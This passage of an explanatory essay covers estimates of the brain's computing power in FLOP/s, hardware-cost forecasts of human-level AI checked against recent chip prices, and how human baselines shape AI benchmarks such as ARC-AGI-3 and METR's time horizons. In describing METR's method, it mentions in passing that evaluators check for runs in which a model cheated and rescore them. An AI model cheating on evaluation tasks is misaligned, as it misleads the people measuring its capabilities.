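Other assumptions about the first two steps widen the range to between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17. Carlsmith calls the inputs "very made-up", although the range seems to agree well with the mechanistic method. The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and it may not make sense to assign a fixed share of it to that task. Carlsmith compares estimating that share to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates.

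### A ceiling from the brain's energy use

The "limit method" is a way to calculate a maximum from the brain's power consumption, which is about 20 watts. Landauer's principle, a law of physics, sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so the brain can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. For example, adding two 8-bit numbers leaves one 8-bit result, erasing at least 8 bits. A computer with the brain's power supply could therefore do at most about 10^21 of these operations per second.

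The brain might not work like an ordinary computer, though. In theory, a machine can carry out a long calculation while erasing almost nothing, as long as it keeps enough information to run every step backwards. If the brain did that, the energy limit would be little help in estimating how many FLOPs it takes to match the brain.

This seems unlikely, because the brain is far from the physical limit. A single spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing one bit. Several, though not all, of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the ceiling holds. Carlsmith found the evidence that the brain wastes energy more persuasive than Landauer's principle, and treats the ceiling as probable rather than a hard physical limit.

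### Comparing how fast information moves

The "communication method" estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information. AI Impacts used traversed edges per second (TEPS), which measures how fast a computer can follow the links in a large random network. If neurons are the points of the network and synapses the links, each spike that crosses a synapse follows one link. The brain's rate is then between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. Applying the same ratio to the brain gives between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

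The weak point is the assumption that the brain evolved the same balance between computing and communication that designers give supercomputers. Other comparisons give quite different answers. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. A V100 chip moves about ten times as much over short distances and 300 times as much over long ones. If the brain's computing power is also no greater than the chip's, it is at most 10^14 FLOP/s.

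A comparison based on memory suggests the opposite. At one byte per synapse, holding what the brain stores would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together would perform at least 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not checked the communication estimates in detail and put little weight on them.

### What the four methods add up to

| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
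| Mechanistic | Spikes at synapses, neurons firing and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina, scaled up in several ways | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | Image recognition | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most 10^21 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | Supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
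| Communication | One V100 | 10^14 or less |

Carlsmith concludes that 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is a plausible range and that 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. He puts the chance that the task needs more than 10^21 at less than 10 percent. These probabilities are one person's judgement. The experts were not a representative sample, and Carlsmith suspects that the way they were chosen favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

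### Enough is not the same as equivalent

Carlsmith's conclusion is about how much computing would be enough to do what the brain does. People often shorten it to "the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s", which is a different claim. Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a town that wants to build a brick bridge, but whose engineers can study only a steel one. They might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough to do the same job. That wouldn't show that 50,000 bricks were too few, and it would be odd to say that the steel bridge "equals" 100,000 bricks.

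The difference affects estimates of how many people a computer could match. If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do one brain's work, a computer that fast could match at least one person, given the right software and enough memory. But if better software needed only 10^13 FLOP/s, the same computer could match 100 people.

An "equivalent" figure needs a further rule to pick out one number, and Carlsmith finds problems with each of the obvious candidates. The rule could be the least computing that would do the brain's tasks by any method, but that minimum may depend on algorithms nobody has discovered. It could require the software to work the same way as the brain, but then someone has to decide how close the resemblance must be, and Sandberg and Bostrom's levels show that the estimate depends heavily on that choice. Or it could count only software that people could realistically create, but then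 the answer depends on the state of engineering as well as on the brain.

The estimate also depends on the task, as Nordhaus's two very different comparisons of a computer with a person showed. Moravec rates human beings at under one instruction per second for general-purpose calculation and at 10^14 for vision. Each number is the speed a computer would need to match the brain at that task, not the speed of the brain itself.

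### Is the retina typical?

Estimates that scale up from the retina assume that it resembles the rest of the brain. But the retina changes less with experience, its cells have fewer connections, and signals flow through it almost entirely in one direction, while circuits elsewhere contain many loops. The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. For example, it can anticipate where a moving object is going and adjust to bright or dim light. These points suggest that Moravec's figure is too low.

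Moravec replied that vision matters so much to survival that evolution has probably packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, which would make a brain estimate scaled up from the retina too high. Some retina experts who spoke to Carlsmith were fairly sympathetic to this kind of scaling.

In Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone says the retina is well understood mainly because researchers can easily control its input and record its output. If neuroscientists had instead explained it because it is simple, their success would be weak evidence about the cortex. Models predict the retina's behaviour fairly well without any mysterious computation inside its neurons. That is some reason to trust simple models of neurons elsewhere, but it doesn't settle which scaling factor to use, and the choices differ a thousandfold.

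### What FLOP/s leaves out

A computer with enough FLOP/s can still fail because it has too little memory or can't move data to its processors quickly enough. When Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain-sized network, storing the strengths of its synapses would have taken 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so the program had to regenerate the network's anatomy at every step.

This problem may be serious. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone suggested that much of the brain's hardware may be used to store and look up memories. The brain stores memories where it computes, whereas a conventional computer has to find each item, fetch it and write it back, which may take many extra operations.

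Carlsmith assumes that the computer has as much memory and bandwidth as it needs to keep its processors busy. This is a reasonable way to isolate processing speed, but it means that a real computer's FLOP/s alone can't establish whether it could do a brain's work. Moravec estimated memory separately. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte for each MIPS in his estimate of its speed. Computers that people found comfortable to use usually had the same ratio. The match depends on a guess about how much one synapse stores.

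### Can anyone count the brain's computation?

A more basic objection is that the brain doesn't do floating-point arithmetic. It is noisy, it has no central clock, and its signals depend on chemistry that varies continuously. Carlsmith answers that the estimates assume only that a computer performing enough FLOPs could do the same tasks. Imitating brain chemistry might still take a great deal of arithmetic, which is one reason the true requirement could be higher than the estimates.

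The objection that neuroscientists don't yet know what to count is harder to answer. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried standard neuroscience methods on a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor. They could observe and alter every part of it, yet the methods failed to usefully explain how the chip processed information. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But as of 2020, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Marblestone thought this was because the right settings for the model are hard to find, and saw no reason why the worm would need huge amounts of computing.

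Marblestone also thought it very unlikely that a large number of neuroscientists would ever agree on a FLOP/s figure for the brain. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, one possible position is that nobody can say anything useful until scientists understand the brain's molecular processes in detail. People who hold that view should avoid rating computers in brains at all, and others should at least keep the whole range of estimates in the calculation. If a brain performs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a computer that performs 10^17 FLOP/s matches between one and 10,000 people.

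## Turning brain estimates into prices and dates

An analyst can multiply an estimate of the brain's computing power by the hourly price of computing and compare the result with a wage. Grace (2015) put the price at about 10^-13 dollars per hour for each FLOP/s of computing power. If doing a brain's work takes 10^16 FLOP/s, the hardware costs 10^16 × 10^-13 dollars, or $1,000, an hour. Given a rate at which prices fall, the analyst can also calculate the year when the machine will cost no more than a person.

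Grace's price is about what a buyer would pay for hardware that costs $3 per billion FLOP/s and runs day and night for three years, or roughly 26,000 hours. If the hardware sits idle at night, each hour of work costs more.

### Five brains at 2015 prices

Grace applied this price to estimates by Moravec, Kurzweil, and Sandberg and Bostrom. Moravec's estimate was 100 million MIPS, so Grace first converted it to FLOP/s using a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had found among past computers, in which millions of FLOP/s equal 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. That gives about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

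| Estimate of the brain | FLOP/s | Cost per hour in 2015 | Year the cost reaches $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 3 × 10^13 | $3 | About 2009 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, individual neurons | 10^18 | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, detailed electrical activity | 10^22 | $1 billion | 2043 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10^25 | $1 trillion | 2055 |

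The years are calculated on the assumption that the price of computing falls tenfold every four years. At that rate, a 300-billion-fold difference between price estimates corresponds to a 46-year difference between dates.

The estimate in the first row could already be tested in 2015. Grace noted that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, the robot revolution should have begun by then. It hadn't, so at least one of those assumptions was wrong, but the calculation couldn't show which.

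### A formula for the date

AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) expresses the same reasoning as a formula:

T = log_R(H ÷ C)

T is the number of years until a computer can match the brain's computing power for the same cost as a human. H is the performance per dollar this requires, C is today's performance per dollar, and R is the factor by which performance per dollar grows each year. If H is 100 times C, T is the time it takes for performance per dollar to grow a hundredfold. A negative T means hardware has already passed the target.

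To find H, AI Impacts started with its estimate for the brain from the comparison with supercomputers, 10^16 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It assumed that a person earns about $100 an hour and that a computer lasts three years, so a computer as expensive as a person would cost $2.6 million. Dividing the brain estimate by that price gives 4 to 130 billion FLOP/s per dollar. Cheap hardware in 2017 provided 0.3 to 30 billion. R was between 1.16 and 1.78.

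The earliest date combines the lowest H with the highest C:

log_1.16(0.4 × 10^10 ÷ 30 × 10^9) = −14 years

The latest date combines the highest H with the lowest C:

log_1.16(13 × 10^10 ÷ 0.3 × 10^9) = 41 years

Human-level hardware therefore arrived, or will arrive, between about 2003 and 2058.

Both ends of this range use the slow growth rate, 1.16. Slow growth means hardware will take longer to reach a future target, but also that it passed any earlier target longer ago. At 1.78, the range is only about −3.5 to 10.5 years, or roughly 2014 to 2028. The published range is a fair outer limit, but neither end of it applies if growth is expected to be fast.

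The $2.6 million price also assumes that the machine earns $100 an hour around the clock for three years. At 2,000 hours a year, it would earn $600,000 over the same period. Using the lower figure raises H by a factor of 4.4 and delays every date by about ten years at the slow growth rate, or two and a half at the fast one. The higher figure is reasonable if there is enough work to keep the machine busy day and night, doing the hours of more than four employees. A machine that answers customers only during office hours should be valued at $600,000.

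AI Impacts also ran the calculation with probability distributions instead of endpoints, and with a much wider range of brain estimates. It gave a 30 percent chance that human-level hardware already existed in 2017, a 45 percent chance that it would arrive between then and 2040, and a 25 percent chance that it would come later. It said it was not confident in these figures.

### A $1,000 brain or a $1 million one

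Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, forecast that machines costing about $1,000 would be powerful enough to match the brain in the 2020s. He expected supercomputers to reach that level sooner, but he thought nobody would waste a machine costing tens of millions of dollars on work that any person can do when it could be solving scientific problems that nothing else could.

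Grace found the $1,000 threshold hard to understand. A machine at that price that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and it could earn several hundred times that. Grace expected someone to build an AI by the time the hardware cost $1 million, roughly the value of a machine that replaces a $50-an-hour worker and runs continuously for three years. If prices fall tenfold every four years, hardware takes 12 years to drop from $1 million to $1,000. Grace and Moravec roughly agreed about the price of computing, so most of the gap between their dates comes from their choice of threshold.

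Grace's threshold seems better for comparing a machine with a wage. Moravec was right that scientists might outbid employers for scarce supercomputers, but that competition would show up in the price. An employer who can get the computing power for less than a wage has no reason to wait until it costs $1,000.

Moravec's targets changed over the years. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls first estimating 10^12 operations per second and hoping, in 1974, that an Apollo-scale project could reach that in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s the target was 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s it became 10^14 in a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The last target required 100 times as much computing per dollar as the one before, but the date barely changed, because new data suggested that prices were falling faster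 than Moravec had thought.

### Kurzweil's milestones

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and forecast when that much computing would cost $1,000 or less. The last column below is calculated from the other three.

| Year | What the money buys | Price | Growth per year needed since the previous milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
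| 2023 | One human brain | $1,000 | |
| 2037 | One human brain | 1 cent | 2.3 times |
| 2049 | All human brains | $1,000 | 2.6 times |
| 2059 | All human brains | 1 cent | 3.2 times |

Elsewhere in the essay, the date for a personal computer with the capacity of a brain is around 2020.

Kurzweil got his third milestone, the forecast about all human brains, by multiplying his estimate for one brain by a population of ten billion and reading the date off the same price curve. This adds no evidence about minds. Anyone who accepts the first milestone and the growth rate has to accept the third, and any error in the estimate for one brain would also affect the third.

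The predicted dates depend mostly on the assumed growth rate. Kurzweil thought improvement was accelerating, with computing per dollar doubling every three years early in the twentieth century and every year by 2001. On that view, a further ten-billion-fold improvement takes only 26 years. Kurzweil also argued that even large errors in the brain estimate would move the dates by relatively few years, which is true if growth is fast. But if performance per dollar grows 16 percent a year, the slow rate in AI Impacts' formula, each tenfold error moves the date by more than 15 years.

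Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, sets a later schedule for the early 2030s but predicts faster growth afterwards. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the book forecasts that $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26, the capacity of all human brains, by the mid-2040s. That is a billionfold improvement in about 13 years, or nearly fivefold every year.

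The book uses this schedule to date the Singularity, Kurzweil's term for a profound and disruptive change in human capability. On this schedule, if the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing in the mid-2040s, each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts saw no clear reason why the disruption should require a billion times that capacity, since by the same reasoning a year's new machines would already match all human brains in the early 2030s.

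### Checking the forecasts against chip prices

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second. Bit-operations are the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each. Dividing by 16 gives the rate for 16-bit arithmetic, about 9 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, so $1,000 bought about 9 × 10^13 FLOP/s.

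Kurzweil forecast in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. At the start of that year, it bought about 3.5 × 10^13, short of the forecast by a factor of nearly 600. By the end of 2025, it was still short by a factor of about 230. Adjusting for inflation since 2001 would roughly halve that gap, as would counting 8-bit operations, but doing both would still leave a factor of more than 50.

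The main reason is that growth didn't keep accelerating. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. It also finds that Nvidia's GB300 chip is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is about the same yearly rate over nine years. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every year would have raised that factor to more than 200,000.

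If 49 percent annual growth continues, $1,000 will buy 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s in about 2039. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the growth rate, 36 to 66 percent a year, gives dates from 2036 to 2043. Even that range may be too narrow, because growth is uneven. It was only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then rose to roughly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

Moravec's forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s was much more accurate. Chips had almost reached that target at the end of 2025. If the target is converted to 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, as Grace does, they reached it around the start of 2023.

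Kurzweil's forecast can be made to fit too. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a reader's review of the newer book, reports that Kurzweil now puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second. At that figure, $1,000 buys a brain's worth of computing in about 2026, three years late instead of 16. There may be good reasons for the lower estimate, which is within Carlsmith's range. But a fair score for the 2001 forecast has to use the 2001 estimate, because otherwise a forecaster could excuse any missed date by lowering the estimate afterward.

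Repeating Grace's calculation, assuming chips run continuously for three years, gives a price of about 4 × 10^-16 dollars per FLOP/s per hour. That is about 230 times cheaper than in 2015, although part of the fall probably comes from counting less precise arithmetic. At this price, Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power costs about a cent an hour to match, and Kurzweil's 10^16 costs about $4. Sandberg and Bostrom's three estimates cost roughly $400, $4 million and $4 billion an hour. Carlsmith's range, from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, costs between half a cent and $44 an hour.

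The chips of late 2025 also exceed most of AI Impacts' range for H. If performance per dollar grows 49 percent a year, chips will pass the top of that range, 13 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, around the end of 2026. Using the $600,000 machine instead of the $2.6 million one moves that date to about 2030.

These prices understate the cost of a working computer. Epoch AI counts the chip but not the server around it, and it uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach. It prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, which is less than an outside buyer would pay. If the true cost is three times as high, every date becomes later by less than three years.

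### The software objection

On these figures, hardware with the computing power of a brain has been cheaper than a skilled worker for some time, unless the brain needs more than about 10^17 FLOP/s. Yet machines have not taken every job. The usual explanation is that a computer also needs the right program, and chip prices can't be used to predict when anyone will write it.

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued against Kurzweil in a magazine article, which AI Impacts summarizes in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. Allen said human-level software would have to come from understanding the brain in detail, copying brains, or inventing something equivalent from scratch, and he thought all three unlikely by 2045. He argued that science advances irregularly, and that the more researchers learn about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be. He also argued that copying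 a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, which a scan doesn't reveal. AI Impacts thought Allen hadn't offered enough evidence to settle the matter, because slow progress and a long way to go don't establish that researchers will miss a particular date.

In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come from reverse engineering the brain. Scanners were improving exponentially, and Kurzweil expected working models to follow soon after the data. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil called it conservative to expect detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years, and pointed to Lloyd Watts, who had already modelled more than a dozen regions involved in hearing. AI Impacts also noted that Kurzweil argued that software would develop quickly but didn't compare its speed with that of hardware,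 so the argument doesn't show that the software would be ready on time.

Moravec instead thought that AI improves as quickly as researchers' computers do, because faster computers let researchers find out what works. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) challenged this in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*. He asked why, if progress depends on the power of each researcher's computer, we shouldn't fire most of the researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest.

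Moravec replied with a simple model. A researcher and a basic computer each cost $100,000 a year, the computer starts at 100 MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year. If 1,000 researchers each use a basic computer, their machines are powerful enough for human-level AI in year 20. If all but ten researchers lose their jobs and those ten each get a $10 million-a-year supercomputer, the machines are powerful enough in year 14. But ten people probably couldn't make all the necessary discoveries by then. Even if they did, few uses would justify $10 million a year, so most people would have to wait several more years.

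Hanson pointed out that the model lacked its most important part, a rule for how many discoveries a given number of researchers with given computers will make. Without one, the model can't predict when AI will arrive. He also thought Moravec's examples were unrepresentative. Chess, speech recognition and image analysis had improved with faster machines, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they seemed limited by computing power. They worked instead on problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew. Moravec answered that those researchers had copied only the conscious surface of thought, and that the unconscious part needs enormous computing power and knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computers, but still considered computing power the "pacing factor".

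### What hardware predicted after 2015

The software came from neural networks rather than a reverse-engineered brain. These programs learn from examples by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. In the 2024 book, Kurzweil recalls that Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early one-layer network, said in 1964 that adding layers would overcome its main weakness. Networks with many layers remained impractical for decades, and most researchers ignored them until cheap hardware and large collections of examples made them work in the mid-2010s. Computing per dollar grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016.

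This history supports Moravec more than Allen. The basic idea existed long before the machines it needed, and it succeeded once they became cheap enough. *Reflections on 2025* (Albanie, 2025) describes the same thing on a smaller scale. Albanie spent months at Oxford designing specialised programs for computer vision, but in early 2021 a simple system trained with far more computing power beat them.

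But Moravec's argument needs more than cheap chips. Grace calculated the price of the computing needed to *run* a brain. Neural networks also need computing to *learn*, and developers can get more of it by spending more. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Performance per dollar grew 1.49-fold a year and spending on training grew 3.5-fold, so most of the increase came from higher spending.

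Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, usually called Bio Anchors, is the best test case for forecasts built on brain estimates. Cotra used five biological comparisons to estimate how much computing it would take to train a human-level AI, then calculated when developers could afford it. One comparison used the computing done by the brain. Another used all the computing done by animal nervous systems during evolution, about 10^45 FLOPs. For scale, training GPT-3, the most advanced AI of 2020, took about 10^23. The forecast centred on the 2050s.

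Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in 2026, compares each part of Cotra's forecast with what happened. Cotra was close on both the price of computing and developers' willingness to spend. The large error was in algorithmic progress, which is how much more developers can get from the same computing. Cotra had assumed about 30 percent a year, based mainly on one paper on image recognition, but the actual rate was about 200 percent. This and smaller errors led Cotra to expect effective computing to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. When John Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

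Better software also makes trained models cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year for leading models, far faster than the price of chips.

Cotra had acknowledged this weakness, writing that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model. A related but less noticed problem was the basis for Cotra's guess that the algorithms of 2020 were about 300 times less efficient than the brain. The guess relied partly on comparisons between other machines and living things, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, the commenter David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later, however good the algorithms were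 at the time.

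## Choosing the tasks and the people to compare with

The result of a comparison based on finished work rather than computing power depends on which tasks the tester picks and which people attempt them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent on one test that compares machines with people and 20.8 percent on another.

### How a human baseline is made

To make a human baseline, a tester recruits people, has them do the tasks under fixed conditions, and reduces their results to one figure, such as an average score or a median time. Every step involves a choice that can change the figure, and readers often can't find out what the tester chose. In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues examined 115 human baselines, found shortcomings in the methods, and argued that baselines need more rigour and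 disclosure before anyone can draw meaningful conclusions from them.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' knowledge of chemistry and biology, lists what developers should disclose about a human baseline, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the tester recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the machine's. Developers with no human baseline should explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard. The developers gave many of the details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

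ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, has one of the better-documented human baselines. The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes testing 486 members of the public in San Francisco. Each came for a 90-minute session and had one attempt at each game, with a prompt to stop after 20 minutes and a cutoff at 30.

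The foundation paid $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for every game solved. A few people responded by rushing and abandoning hard games to try more easy ones. The foundation thought these players had misunderstood the bonus and excluded their sessions, which probably made people look somewhat better. Effort may have affected the other players' results too. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, so many players seem to have given up long before they ran out of time. A $50 bonus might have produced a different baseline.

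### What "humans can solve it" means

The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-3, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. But ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, across the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. In 15 of the 25 games, fewer than half the players finished.

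These figures are compatible because a group has many chances to succeed. If each person has a 40 percent chance of finishing a game, there is a 95 percent chance that at least two people in a group of ten will finish it. A typical member of the public would score well below 100 percent, so a machine that finishes every game has done much better.

The same thing happened with the first ARC-AGI test, which used still pictures. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* describes an independent study of 1,729 people recruited online, who averaged 64 percent on the public evaluation puzzles. Yet 99 percent of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten people assigned to them. A machine scoring between these two figures could be described as above or below human level, depending on which figure was used.

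ARC-AGI-3 also compares the number of moves a machine makes with a human baseline. If the baseline is *h* moves and the machine takes *a* moves, the machine scores (*h* ÷ *a*)² on that level of the game, up to a cap. A machine that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. At first, *h* was the number of moves the second-best player took. ARC Prize later switched to the median player, partly because one lucky run could set an unreasonably strict standard.

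That median includes only people who completed the level. If four out of ten did, the machine has to match the median of those four. Leaving out those who got stuck makes people look more efficient than they are as a group.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time to measure how difficult a task is. Its main result for each model is a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

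1. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete tasks as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of two hours and eight hours give four hours.
2. The model attempts each task six times, within a limit on tokens and time. METR checks for runs in which the model cheated and rescores them.
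3. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

One way to write the curve is

p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^b]

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. Suppose h is four hours and b is 1. The model then succeeds on 80 percent of one-hour tasks, 50 percent of four-hour tasks and 20 percent of 16-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon, which METR also publishes for real models, would be one hour.

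A four-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, though people often take it to mean that the machine can work for four hours. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The horizon also doesn't include what the run cost.

The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks, some of which the model may never complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

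METR also excludes long jobs that are collections of short ones. It counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. A single long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier repairs can understand.

### How far the horizons have grown

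In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year.

METR needed harder tasks to measure the newest models. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. When a model can do nearly all of them, there is little evidence of how long a task must be for its success rate to fall to half. Ajeya Cotra, who joined METR after writing Bio Anchors, discussed this problem in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.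 The human times for the longest tasks were also more likely to be guesses, because timing people on them is expensive. METR warned in May that readings above 16 hours on the old tasks were unreliable. The 27-hour figure comes from the newer, harder set.

### Objections to the time horizon

METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who completed it. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in three and five hours, and the other two give up after eight hours each. METR would record a length of about 3.9 hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times, but the four people spent 24 hours in total, or 12 hours per success. Ignoring the failures makes the task look shorter and a machine that completes it look less capable.

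ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR thinks its times probably overstate how long an expert would need, because the people it hires, whom it compares to new hires or freelancers, know much less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. A machine with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do what an experienced employee does in a day.

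In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that the people METR compared models with were a small, biased sample of the researchers' peers. METR replies that they are skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That group suits a claim about skilled professionals, but slower people would have given the same models longer time horizons.

The choice of people affects the length of the horizons more than how fast they grow. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With that error, a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR hadn't released the data needed to test one possible bias, which is that stronger people may have been given the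 harder tasks. Those tasks would then look too short, and the horizons may have grown faster than reported.

A more basic objection is that the time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of its difficulty for a machine. *The latest AI scaling graph* praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls it flawed to rate their difficulty by human time. It also criticises using programming tests to make sweeping predictions about all mental work. METR agrees that the horizons apply mainly to software. It found similar exponential growth in other fields, but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. An honest claim should therefore specify the kind of task, as in "27 hours on checkable software tasks", since the same model could have a horizon of minutes elsewhere.

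The tasks are also unusually tidy. METR concedes in its original paper, which Witkin quotes, that a program can score every task, that none involves working with other people or AI agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Their results also dropped substantially when reviewers judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

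Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in the November update that need judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on work that is hard to score, but a 27-hour horizon does not indicate how good they are at it.

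Evidence from inside AI companies raises the same doubt. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI show much shorter horizons in real work. At 80 percent success, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The companies' tasks differ from METR's, so these results don't contradict METR's measurements, but they are a reason not to use those measurements to estimate how many employees a model could replace.

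### The model, its harness and its budget

GPT-6 Astra has two scores on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize runs the benchmark with two harnesses. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other, called a provider adapter, uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For GPT-6 Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize gives the score and total cost at each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it moves. The costs below are rounded to the nearest $100.

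| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
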